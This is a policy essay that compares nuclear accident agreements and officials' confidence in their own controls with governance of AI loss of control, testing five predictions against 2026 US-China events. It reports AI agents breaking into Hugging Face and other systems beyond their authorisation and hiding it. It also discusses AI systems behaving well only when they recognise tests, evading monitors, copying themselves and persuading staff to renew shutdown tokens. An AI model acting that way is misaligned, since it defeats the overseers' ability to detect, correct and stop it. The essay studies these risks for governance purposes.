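The false warning of November 1979 showed how weak these duties were. Brezhnev learned of it from the American press, not from a notice under the agreement. Washington could argue that there had never been a risk of war, because its officers had settled the matter within six minutes, and that a simulated attack on a computer was not an unidentified object. This may be a fair reading of the text, but it means that a government confident in its controls will report the fewest incidents, even if its confidence is misplaced.

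Mutual suspicion helped to produce the 1971 agreement, mainly because the agreement described the danger as common to both arsenals. Neither government had to admit that its own arsenal was more dangerous or accept the other's opinion of it. The State Department wrote that nuclear weapons were a constant concern "even under the most sophisticated command-and-control procedures".

India and Pakistan followed this model. They signed a memorandum on nuclear accidents in Lahore on 21 February 1999, and a few months later they were fighting near Kargil. They turned the memorandum into a full agreement in 2007, within days of the bombing of a train that runs between the two countries. In Arab News' *India, Pakistan Sign Nuclear Deal*, Pakistan's foreign minister called the talks a sign of increasing cooperation after the attack.

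The *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, states in its opening that both countries have "national measures including Command and Control structures" to guard against nuclear accidents. By signing it, each government affirmed that the other had such controls, but not that they were good. After the fighting of May 2025, their ministries criticized each other's controls.

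The agreement between India and Pakistan mainly required each country to tell the other immediately about any nuclear weapon accident that could cause radioactive fallout or a nuclear war, according to Down To Earth's *India, Pak sign `transperancy treaty`* (2007). It ran for five years at a time. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in 2017 that the two countries had extended it until 2022, after first extending it in 2012.

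Suspicion also did more to help than to hinder the agreement between India and Pakistan on reducing the risk from nuclear accidents. *Cooperative measures to support the Indo-Pak Agreement Reducing Risk from Accidents*, a study for Sandia by an Indian and a Pakistani analyst, notes that the agreement rests partly on the hope of preventing one side from mistaking the other's accidental detonation for an attack. Each government can want that protection even if it doesn't trust the other.

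The duty to notify is narrow, though. India's stray missile of March 2022 carried no warhead, so India could argue that this was not a nuclear weapon accident. But a notice would have been most useful while the missile was in the air, when a radar operator in Pakistan could not have known it was unarmed.

### The joint watch of 1999

At the end of the 1990s, engineers feared that older computers would read the year 2000 as 1900 and fail, and the Pentagon worried about how this might affect Russia's missile warning system. In February 1999 an American defence official, Edward Warner, told reporters that the problem posed no danger of an accidental launch. Garamone (1999) reported in *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center* that concern about Russian systems had still led Washington to propose a temporary joint centre in Colorado.

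Ahead of Y2K, American officials trusted their own early-warning systems more than Russia's. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, told a House hearing that he was "less than optimistic" that Russia's systems would work, and said that Russian screens might go blank (Nextgov's *U.S., Russia form Y2K nuke center* (1999)). Time's *U.S. Missile Specialists Start Worrying About Y2K and the Bomb* reported that American warning officers were nervous about Russia's systems but not their own. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* gives a more careful account, in which officials were reasonably confident, though not certain, that their own system would keep working, and less confident about Russia's.

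They may have had good reason. The Pentagon could test its own computers for the fault but not Russia's, and Russia was short of money for such work. But officials who could not see Russia's safeguards may have overestimated the difference between the two systems.

Worry about computers led the United States and Russia to work together on the centre. Russia agreed to the plan, then withdrew from the talks in the spring of 1999 to protest against NATO's bombing during the Kosovo war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*. By September it had returned, and the two defence ministers signed a statement setting up the centre. It would cost about 8 million dollars, according to Government Executive's *U.S., Russia agree to form Y2K early warning center* (1999).

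The watch lasted from 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000. Eighteen Russian officers took part, according to the American Academy, though the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* reports nineteen on New Year's night. They sat beside Americans at Peterson Air Force Base, watched data from American radars and satellites, and could speak to command centres in Russia. If a Russian screen went dark or falsely showed an attack, they could report that the American sensors had detected nothing.

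The centre made *d* smaller in the hotline formula, because an attacker can easily write a false message but would find it harder to fool a room full of foreign officers watching the screens. The Russians still had to trust sensors that belonged to the country they feared most, and the Americans learned nothing from the centre about how well Russia's own system was working.

Days before the new year, the Pentagon said there was no chance of a deadly miscalculation. The Washington Times (1999) also reported the view of Bruce Blair, who thought the computer problem made a launch on a false signal more likely than usual, though he expected any failure to be safe. The Pentagon probably saw some risk too, since it otherwise had little reason to spend $8 million on a joint watch.

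Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed in September 1998 to build a permanent centre in Russia, and American officials hoped that the temporary one would advance that plan. The permanent centre never opened. Suspicion led both governments to put officers in the same room for four weeks when they knew the date on which the danger would arrive, but neither has treated a joint watch as urgent without such a date.

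## How much of the nuclear pattern should carry over to AI?

The year-2000 fault threatened American and Russian computers alike, but American officials worried mainly about Russia's. Governments could easily make a similar judgment about artificial intelligence. Developers in the United States and China both risk loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. We should work out what the nuclear record should lead us to expect before looking at what governments have said about this risk, because otherwise almost any official statement could seem to fit the pattern.

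### What researchers take from nuclear history

According to *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, France prompted the UN Security Council to take up the loss of control over AI and has called for the world to govern the most advanced AI as it governed nuclear technology after 1945.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that draw on nuclear history to recommend policies for AI. Hatz argues that much of the comparison's value does not depend on similarity, in reply to critics who often object that the two technologies are too different to compare. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on its AI infrastructure deters a state from trying to dominate the others. History also supplies warnings, such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to give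 an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Bold proposals like this one also make it easier to discuss bold ones for AI.

The limits she reports are substantial. AI is software with thousands of uses, private companies lead its development, and it changes faster than institutions do. Inspectors would struggle to verify what a rival's systems can do. No event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger of AI, and nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can test which of its outcomes were typical.

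Her favourable conclusion depends partly on her selection of works. She chose only works that engage with nuclear history and recommend something for AI, so writers who thought the comparison useless were unlikely to be included. But applying the confidence gap to AI requires less similarity between the two technologies than modelling an AI treaty on a nuclear one would. The gap concerns officials and organisations rather than uranium, so a difference between the technologies matters only if it changes what officials can see, what they gain by sounding sure, or how failures happen.

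### What should carry over

Perrow thought accidents were most likely where parts interact in unplanned ways and events move too fast for anyone to step in. Many AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, fit this description. An agent that can write code, use passwords and message other agents may combine these abilities in ways its developers never planned, and it may finish before anyone reads the log. Other uses of AI leave plenty of time to step in, for example when a person checks each answer before acting on it.

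Reports of trouble should get lost on the way up, as they did in the armed services, and they have further to travel. With five levels of command that each pass on 70 percent of what they hear, about one incident in six reached the top. If a company's lawyers and managers then tell the government about only 30 percent of what reaches them, ministers learn of

0.7⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 0.05,

or one incident in twenty. These numbers are invented, but companies do have commercial reasons to say little, on top of the usual embarrassment.

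Near misses with AI will probably also be easy to overlook. If a monitor stops an agent that was trying to get round a restriction, the only trace may be a line in a log, and an altered launch panel at Malmstrom left little more evidence than that. One work in Hatz's review recommends that developers decide in advance which events they must report. The Pentagon's accident list shows why this matters, since its definition left out false warnings because they involved no weapon.

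Secrecy in AI protects trade secrets as well as military ones. Hatz cites a study that found secrecy can badly damage an organisation's own deliberations, and another on how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. Secrecy may therefore do more to stop citizens from judging the controls than to stop a rival from copying the technology.

Rivalry gives governments the same reason to praise their own AI controls. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, part of the 2021 final report of the U.S. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and reliable AI weapons. It also found "little evidence" that competitors had equally rigorous procedures. That may have been correct, but the commission could read the Pentagon's rules and had no comparable access to China's or Russia's. It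 could therefore be expected to find little evidence of their safeguards whether or not they existed.

### What is different

In the nuclear states, governments owned the weapons. An American official who criticises an AI company is not admitting a failure by his own department, so he may find it easier to be frank. This difference may shrink. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that the Pentagon has recently awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that the government may become more closely involved with such companies. Rivals may also ignore the distinction. When Google's DeepMind mastered the board game Go with its program AlphaGo, Chinese military analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite.

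AI companies have disclosed some serious incidents within weeks, but the public did not see Parker Jones's 1969 assessment of the Goldsboro bomb until 2013. Quick disclosure should make it harder for a government to overrate its own side, though companies still choose much of what they disclose. It also gives a rival more to criticise, as it did for Brezhnev in 1979.

Outsiders can test some AI models before release, which no foreign or private laboratory could do with a warhead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for independent evaluators inside the AI laboratories, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. These evaluators would resemble a permanent version of the Drell panel's Red Teams. But they could only report what their tests measure, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall,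 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong.

AI also has no agreed standard for control. In 1968 Walske gave weapons designers numerical limits on the risk of accidental detonation, and everyone knew what an accidental detonation was. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even long discussions of losing control rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, AI far short of superintelligence (AI that greatly surpasses human abilities) could already reduce people's control somewhat. A minister could truthfully say that the country has never lost control of AI, meaning that nobody has failed to shut down a system, while a critic using Chin and colleagues' definition could reasonably doubt it.

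The largest difference is that an AI system may itself act against its operators. A capable system might look for gaps in several safeguards at once, whereas a fire does not search for the weak point in a weapon's stronglink switches. Engineers therefore could not multiply the failure rates of AI safeguards as Sandia's engineers did for those switches.

It might also behave well because it recognises a test. Meta's safety policy, according to Chin and colleagues, lists awareness of evaluation among the abilities that could lead to loss of control. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a system is safe or unsafe, and that an unsafe one misbehaves in 80 percent of tests. If the system passes, the chance that it is safe rises to

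1 / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 83 percent.

But if an unsafe system recognises half of the tests and behaves well in those, it passes 60 percent of the time, and the chance is only

1 / (1 + 0.6) = 62.5 percent.

At Malmstrom, people hid the evidence that a safeguard was missing. With AI, the system being tested might hide such evidence itself, and honest officials would then overrate their controls even though no person had misled them.

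### When both sides have the same unsolved problem

A state can make its warheads safer on its own, so it can have fair grounds for trusting them more than a rival's. Very capable AI is different if nobody yet knows how to control it. Rendall and colleagues write that the superpowers took decades to develop their imperfect ways of managing nuclear risk, and that no similar methods exist for AI more advanced than people.

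Let *c* be the yearly chance of a serious failure because the control methods that everyone uses do not work, and let *s* be the extra chance from one country's own carelessness. The country's total risk is about

*c* + *s*.

Suppose *s* is 1 percent in a careful country and 5 percent in a careless one. If *c* is zero, the careless country is five times as dangerous. If *c* is 20 percent, the totals are 21 and 25 percent, and the careless country is only about a fifth more dangerous. The careful country would be right to think itself more careful, but at 21 percent it would still be far from safe.

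How far a national confidence gap is justified therefore depends on how large *c* is compared with *s*, and nobody has measured either. People who expect ordinary engineering discipline to be enough will put *c* near zero, so comparing countries will make as much sense to them for AI as it does for warheads. Those who think the methods are inadequate should care much less about whose laboratories are more careful.

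Countries do differ in their work on AI safety. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, a 2025 commentary from the American research institute RAND, judged that the United States clearly led China in technical safety work. It also said Americans could learn from China's experience with regulation, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. But better safety research often comes with more capable systems, and the leading country will probably face the unsolved problem of control first. An American official could therefore reasonably trust American researchers more than Chinese ones and still think American AI was the greater danger. Officials used to thinking about nuclear weapons might easily miss this, because a technical lead usually made a state's own warheads safer.

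### Five predictions

If the nuclear pattern carries over, governments should behave in five ways. Each prediction would be worth little if nothing could count against it.

1. Governments will describe AI incidents in their own countries as contained. A minister who volunteered that people had lost control, or that luck had prevented a disaster, would be evidence against this. The admission would have to come before a journalist or a court forced it, because Harold Brown expressed such worries only in secret.

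2. They will describe similar incidents abroad as reckless. A fair test needs two incidents of the same kind that did about the same harm, one in each country. If officials repeatedly treated the foreign one as a warning about their own systems, the prediction would fail. It would also fail if they usually took foreign accidents for deliberate attacks, because that means crediting a rival with too much control rather than too little.

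3. Near misses that hurt nobody will raise confidence. Conduct is a better guide here than speeches, because a near miss can change what people do without changing the odds they quote. Lasting restrictions after a harmless incident would count against the prediction. A short pause followed by the old practices would not, and the Air Force kept flying armed bombers for two years after Palomares.

4. Agreements will leave each state to judge its own controls, as the 1971 agreement did with the phrase "as it deems necessary". An agreement that let foreigners or an independent body examine how a state controls its AI would count against this. One that only let inspectors count advanced chips would be a weaker counterexample. Hatz cites a study that considers such checks feasible, but they would measure how much computing power a state has, not whether anyone can stop the systems that run on it.

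5. Governments will deliberately share only simple safety techniques with rivals, because complicated ones require engineers to work together and reveal more. Engineers from rival states working together to control one another's most advanced models would be strong evidence against this.

If governments mostly share rules rather than techniques, the fifth prediction holds, though fear of strengthening a rival may explain this better than the complexity of the techniques. Researchers publish many of their methods, so a complicated technique can cross a border without any government deciding to share it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that scientists from rival countries often work together on AI, and argues that the risk of cooperating on safety depends on the area. RAND raises a concern that applied much less to locks on warheads.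 Developers can use the same training method to make a system follow whatever values they choose, and a test of whether AI can help with cyberattacks can also help train it to carry them out. RAND therefore prefers to discuss risk management and incident reporting with China rather than technical methods.

Some of these predictions are easier to pass than others. Most incidents probably are contained, so officials would often say so even if they were perfectly honest. Suppose biased officials call an incident at home contained 90 percent of the time and honest ones 70 percent. Each such statement then multiplies the odds of bias by only

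0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.3,

and four independent statements multiply them by less than three. The second prediction is a harder test because it compares how the same officials treat two similar events.

### A permissive action link for AI

Hatz writes that Ding's work on sharing nuclear safety technology has lessons for proposals such as "Permissive Action Links for AI". Permissive action links are coded locks on nuclear weapons, and other groups have proposed similar controls for AI. NSCAI wanted autonomous weapons to have built-in features that stop unauthorized people from using them or changing their key settings. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, calls for a mandatory off-switch on all advanced AI systems in its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025).

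*Provably safe systems* (2023) describes a mechanism that stops an AI system by default. The system would need a digital permission token to keep running, and each token would soon expire. Whoever issues the tokens could shut down every system that depends on them by issuing no more. Unlike an off-switch, this mechanism would work even if a command to stop could not reach the system. The paper compares it to breeding dangerous bacteria that need a rare chemical, so that they die if they escape from the laboratory.

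Choosing how long a token lasts raises the always/never dilemma again. If it lasts an hour, a thief can run a stolen system for an hour at most, but any fault that stops new tokens from being issued for longer than that would also shut down every hospital or power grid that relies on such systems. Operators would press for longer tokens or automatic renewal, much as the Air Force, by Blair's account, dealt with an inconvenient lock by setting the code to eight zeroes.

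An AI model, unlike a warhead, can also be copied. A thief can take its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and run them on machines that don't require a token. The check would therefore have to be built into the chips, and it would fail wherever chips without it were available.

A lock of this kind is weakest against loss of control. A PAL does not stop someone who has the code, and an AI system that its operators have started in the normal way has valid tokens. Somebody has to notice that it is misbehaving before the tokens stop. If monitors catch a share *m* of dangerous behaviour in time, and the shutdown works with probability *w*, the two together prevent

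*m* × *w*

of it. With *m* at 50 percent, improving the shutdown from 90 to 99.9 percent raises the total only from 45 to about 50 percent. Improving the monitoring to 90 percent, with the original shutdown, raises it to 81 percent. A capable system might also copy itself elsewhere or persuade an employee to renew its tokens. *Provably safe systems* has a further proposal that helps here, which is to give each program only the access it needs for its task, so that it can do less harm before anyone notices.

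A company would lose money each time it stopped its own product, which is a reason to have somebody else issue the tokens. The Federation of American Scientists reports that bipartisan legislation in the United States has raised the possibility of the government intervening to shut down dangerous systems. But foreign buyers of chips that obeyed an American issuer would have to trust Washington not to switch them off in a dispute. Lord Kennet had a similar worry about Trident in 1995. The principle of an expiring token is already public, so rivals could avoid this dependence by building their own version, as the Soviet Union could after McNaughton's speech.

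Sharing safety technology might still make things worse. RAND warns that "seatbelts and brakes" could encourage Chinese organisations to use AI in more dangerous places, including military systems where a slightly safer but still unreliable program could start a crisis. American officials had the same fear about giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons. The warning applies equally to Washington, which would be tempted to trust its own expiring tokens too much.

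## Do statements and surveys about AI control fit the pattern so far?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from American companies broke into computer systems without permission. By November, the American and Chinese governments were discussing how to warn each other about such events. Officials' statements from those months are the best available test of the five predictions. Opinion polls are a weaker test, since the public knows little about anyone's safeguards, but they show whether people outside government share the distrust.

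### Whom people trust to regulate AI

In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the American and Chinese governments, and the European Union (EU) to regulate AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the answers of 28,333 people outside the United States and 3,605 Americans. The table gives the percentage who had a lot of trust or some trust in each, for six of the countries and the 25-country median.

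| | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| Median of 25 countries | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |

In 21 of the 25 countries, more people trusted their own country than trusted China. The exceptions were Argentina, Greece, Kenya and Nigeria. In 17 of the 24 countries outside the United States, more people trusted their own country than trusted the United States, though in Israel and Brazil the difference was only a point or two.

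Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI more than they trusted China, by 31 points. But 47 percent distrusted their own country on AI, and Americans trusted the EU about as much as the United States. The gap with China therefore reflects a very low opinion of Chinese regulation rather than an especially high opinion of American regulation. YouGov's survey on nuclear weapons found something similar. Americans were more worried about their own arsenal than about Britain's or France's, but they were much more worried about China's than their own.

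Most of these answers probably reflect how people feel about a country rather than what they know about its rules. In Turkey, 55 percent of those with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, against 21 percent of those with an unfavourable view. The figures for the United States were 57 and 12 percent. Under a Republican president, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats, including those who lean toward each party, trusted the United States on AI. Trust in one's own country was highest in India of all 25 countries, yet fewer than half of Indian adults had heard even a little about AI.

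Doubts about Chinese skill don't explain the American distrust. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, in which 36 percent said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent said the United States was, 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and a third were not sure. Hecker complained that Americans dismissed China's nuclear scientists as copyists, but many Americans think China is ahead in AI and still do not trust it.

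Pew did not poll people in China, so its figures cover only one side of the rivalry. Someone who doubts that a country can regulate AI effectively may be thinking of jobs or privacy rather than systems that escape human control. The wording of the question matters too. The Ukrainian site dev.ua, citing Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, reports that 31 percent of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the survey, against an average of 54 percent. Pew found 44 percent for Americans and 22 percent for Greeks, so the Stanford figure must come from a different survey.

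Pew's figures also predate the break-ins. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026), based on surveys in three dozen countries between February and May 2026, also found that more people had confidence in Xi Jinping than in Donald Trump. Trust in a country on AI tends to follow general opinion of that country, so China's disadvantage may have shrunk since 2025 without any change in how either country controls its AI.

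### After the break-ins

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. The Australian government later said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals. VOA, which the US government funds, reported both incidents in *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Anthropic has also disclosed that its models broke into three outside organisations during tests.

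American officials responded mostly by talking about China. Johnson (2026), in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*, reported that after the hacks Trump and his officials consistently cited fears of Chinese dominance in AI when they argued for fewer rules. On 1 October Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, warned against overregulating AI and urged the government to work more closely with industry to counter China, according to Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*. Neither argument is about whether American companies can control their agents, and the US could have a serious control problem even if it is right to fear falling behind China.

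Trump came closer to claiming control before his September summit with Xi. He opposed new rules that might slow the technology down but said American authorities could step in if necessary, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). His claim about this safeguard is hard to check. The Pentagon made a similar claim in 1980, when Brown assured Carter that people would always catch the computers' mistakes.

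Trump sounded less sure by 20 November, when he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence". "Problem is, it may be too super," he said, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Unlike Brown, who had expressed his worries about NORAD's computers in a secret memo, Trump spoke publicly in the White House briefing room, but he was talking about AI in general and did not admit any particular failure.

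In the same weeks, the White House was dealing with outages at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, carrying a Wall Street Journal report, attributes them to patches for software flaws that AI had found. The outages are a small test of how candid the government is about embarrassing events, though they were not cases of AI escaping control. Democrats, who were about to take control of Congress, said the administration had been slow to explain the outages and at times too deferential to technology companies. The National's *US cyber director who called Iran a ‘perpetual bad cyber actor’ departs* (2026) reports that the government had not confirmed whether foreign hackers caused any of them.

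Trump replaced Cairncross that month. A person familiar with the decision said Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Sagan would expect an organisation in trouble to blame one person, but it is not clear that this happened here, because Cairncross had also clashed with colleagues and with industry over how to oversee AI. He had carried out an executive order of June 2026 that was meant to give the government a better view of models before their release. The order is evidence that Washington was not simply complacent, although it came before the Hugging Face break-in and so was not a response to it.

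### Developers who doubt themselves

The developers' behaviour fits the nuclear pattern least. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it paused more training in September. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted independent evaluators in his own company as well as in others. Nobody running the Strategic Air Command did anything comparable, and the engineers who thought nuclear weapons were unsafe argued about it in secret.

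Some of the speeches may be advertising, since calling a product dangerously powerful can help to sell it. A pause is better evidence that the developers are worried, because it costs money and gives competitors time. It is still weak evidence of lasting caution, since a laboratory can stop for two weeks and then go back to working as it did before.

One part of the nuclear pattern may hold for AI. Engineers at Sandia doubted their weapons more than officials did, and AI developers have likewise been more worried than political leaders. Unlike the Sandia engineers, AI developers voice their worries in public, so the White House cannot claim it didn't know about them. After the break-ins, it initially argued for fewer rules despite those warnings.

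Confidence in control can decide whether racing a rival makes sense. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the view that a country should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as the best human experts, before its rivals do. The paper illustrates this view with a simple game in which a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. Racing scores higher whatever the rival does, although both countries would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

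The game leaves out the chance that a country loses control of what it builds. Suppose that a racing country has a chance *p* of losing control and then scores nothing. Racing alone is now worth

4 × (1 − *p*),

which is less than 3 if *p* is above 25 percent. A government that puts *p* at 5 percent would still gain by racing against a rival that holds back, with a score of 3.8. One that puts *p* at 40 percent would score 2.4 and do better to hold back too. If the rival races, however, racing remains the better choice at any *p* below 100 percent, because the alternative scores 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that their numbers only rank the outcomes, so the 25 percent threshold has no special meaning. But a government that overrates its own controls could enter a race that a better-informed one would avoid, and its rival would then have a reason to join.

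Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing, but they also set out the case for it. Many who favour racing accept that AI might escape control, but expect researchers to solve that problem first. They also argue that researchers need more capable systems to study, so slowing down would delay safety work too. If they are right, a country could reduce *p* by moving faster. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't settle this, since one could equally see it as a useful lesson from a capable system or as proof that developers were moving too fast.

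### How the Chinese side reacted

In the summer of 2026, Chinese officials could have criticized the United States as Brezhnev did after the false warning of November 1979, because American AI agents had broken into outside systems and an American ally had complained. But Xi did not do so at the White House on 24 September. He said that "we have both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He was calling on both countries to manage their rivalry, so he seems to have credited the United States with the same ability as China, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

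Xi's remark was polite but also confident. If nobody yet knows how to control very capable systems, he was too sure about both countries. His remark therefore fits the expectation that leaders will overrate control, but not that they will overrate only their own country's.

Researchers in China treated the incident as a shared problem. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University cited it as a reason continued communication had become more vital. The centre also complained that China had set out no clear public agenda for the new talks, which left the United States to shape many of the topics. The newsletter AI Safety in China collected similar views from other Chinese scholars in May. One listed loss of control over AI agents among cross-border risks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued that the harder each side seeks security through a technological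 lead, the less secure both may become. She wanted the two countries to exchange incident reports and methods for testing models.

These are scholars, not officials, and Chinese academics have good reasons not to criticise China's own controls in public. Their restraint towards the United States is more informative, because harshly criticising American AI would have carried little risk at home.

Chinese state media were gentle too, at least before the leaders met again in November. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a New York speech about the planned talks that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences over AI (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), a report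 by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, covered his remarks about friendship, shared risks and avoiding misunderstandings but left out the warning about illusions. American leaders praised Pakistan's nuclear security in 2009, when they needed its army. Beijing may similarly have preferred not to quarrel with Washington just before a summit, so the mild coverage is weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe.

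### Judging the rival's models

Bessent was harsher about Chinese AI than Xi had been about American AI. On 20 November he said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Those attackers were using the models on purpose, whereas the agents at Hugging Face had gone beyond what their operators allowed, so Bessent did not judge two similar incidents differently. But "dangerous" also fairly describes models whose agents broke into a company, and he applied it only to the Chinese ones.

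In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) treated American and Chinese models more evenly. It pointed out that the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and it expected Chinese models to soon have similar abilities and "pose comparable risks". If so, American models were more dangerous than Chinese ones that spring because they were more capable.

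US officials can test many Chinese AI models directly because Chinese companies publish them for anyone to download. With Chinese warheads, they had to rely on impressions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested some of the models, and in 2025 it judged those from DeepSeek less secure than American ones. It ran the same tests on both countries' models, which is a much better basis for trusting one's own side over a rival than nuclear officials ever had.

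These evaluations have weaknesses too. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it is not a neutral judge. It tests finished models, and a model that resists misuse in a test may still misbehave as an agent on a company's network. The agents at Hugging Face came from a leading American developer. A country can therefore have good evidence that its models are harder to misuse than a rival's and still know little about which country is more likely to lose control.

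### A channel without an umpire

The American and Chinese governments first held formal talks on AI on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as "setting up the table" rather than a negotiation meant to produce immediate results. After Trump visited China in May 2026, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a new dialogue. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that their shared concern was misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. Two governments can easily agree about that danger because neither has to admit a fault of its own.

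Loss of control is harder to discuss because the system that fails belongs to one of the two countries. Arab48 reported that Bessent nevertheless said before the September summit that the two sides had discussed uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents, as well as cyberattacks by non-state groups. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and the Chinese State Council confirmed both the next day. The two announcements are nearly identical, but the American one uses "super intelligence" throughout where the Chinese one uses "AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said that the leaders had agreed on the American term.

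The White House did not say which agencies would run the channel, how it would work or what kinds of incidents would require its use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, also spoke to VOA and expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

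The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's test, but it might not meet Chan's, because no hospital closed. Under Chan's threshold, the two governments would not report near misses through the channel, just as the Pentagon left false warnings off its list of nuclear accidents. Under Triolo's, they might have to send so many notices that officials would stop reading them carefully.

Triolo also pointed out that before the two countries could agree on when to tell each other about serious AI incidents, each government would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report them. A government that trusts its companies and leaves reporting to them will have less to pass on, and its rival cannot tell whether a year with few reports reflects good controls or poor reporting. The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union had the same weakness, since each side decided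 for itself whether an event was serious enough to report.

The plans became slightly more ambitious in November, when Bessent said in New York that the two countries expected to share what they had learned about testing advanced models before release and about keeping people in charge of them. This would go further than the nuclear hotline, which lets leaders talk but does not involve their technical staff. But it would not let either country inspect the other's laboratories, and each would choose which practices to describe.

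Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader version from Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Bessent did not explain what counts as a major operation or how one country could check the other's promise. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation takes part in the decision but may not control it.

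People outside government have taken one small step towards a common standard. In November 2025 more than thirty Americans and Chinese, including the former senior Pentagon official Colin Kahl, met in Dubai to discuss how to sort AI risks into levels. They worked through scenarios to understand what each side meant by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). Without an agreed meaning, an American report that a company had briefly lost control of an agent could alarm Beijing needlessly, or a Chinese report could reassure Washington too much.

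### How the predictions fared

| Prediction | Score | Evidence that decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments call AI incidents at home contained | Supported, weakly | Trump's assurance that the authorities could step in |
| They call similar incidents abroad reckless | Untested | No matching pair of incidents to compare |
| Harmless near misses raise confidence | Contradicted for developers, untested for governments | OpenAI's pauses |
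| Agreements leave each state to judge its own controls | Supported | The incident channel and the Shenzhen promise |
| States deliberately share only simple safety techniques | Untested | An exchange of testing practices that Bessent only expects |

The prediction about incidents at home has the weakest support. American officials did not claim that the agents had never escaped control, and Trump later voiced a general worry in public. When asked about control, officials mostly responded with arguments about China. They may have believed the safeguards were adequate, or thought losing the race would be worse.

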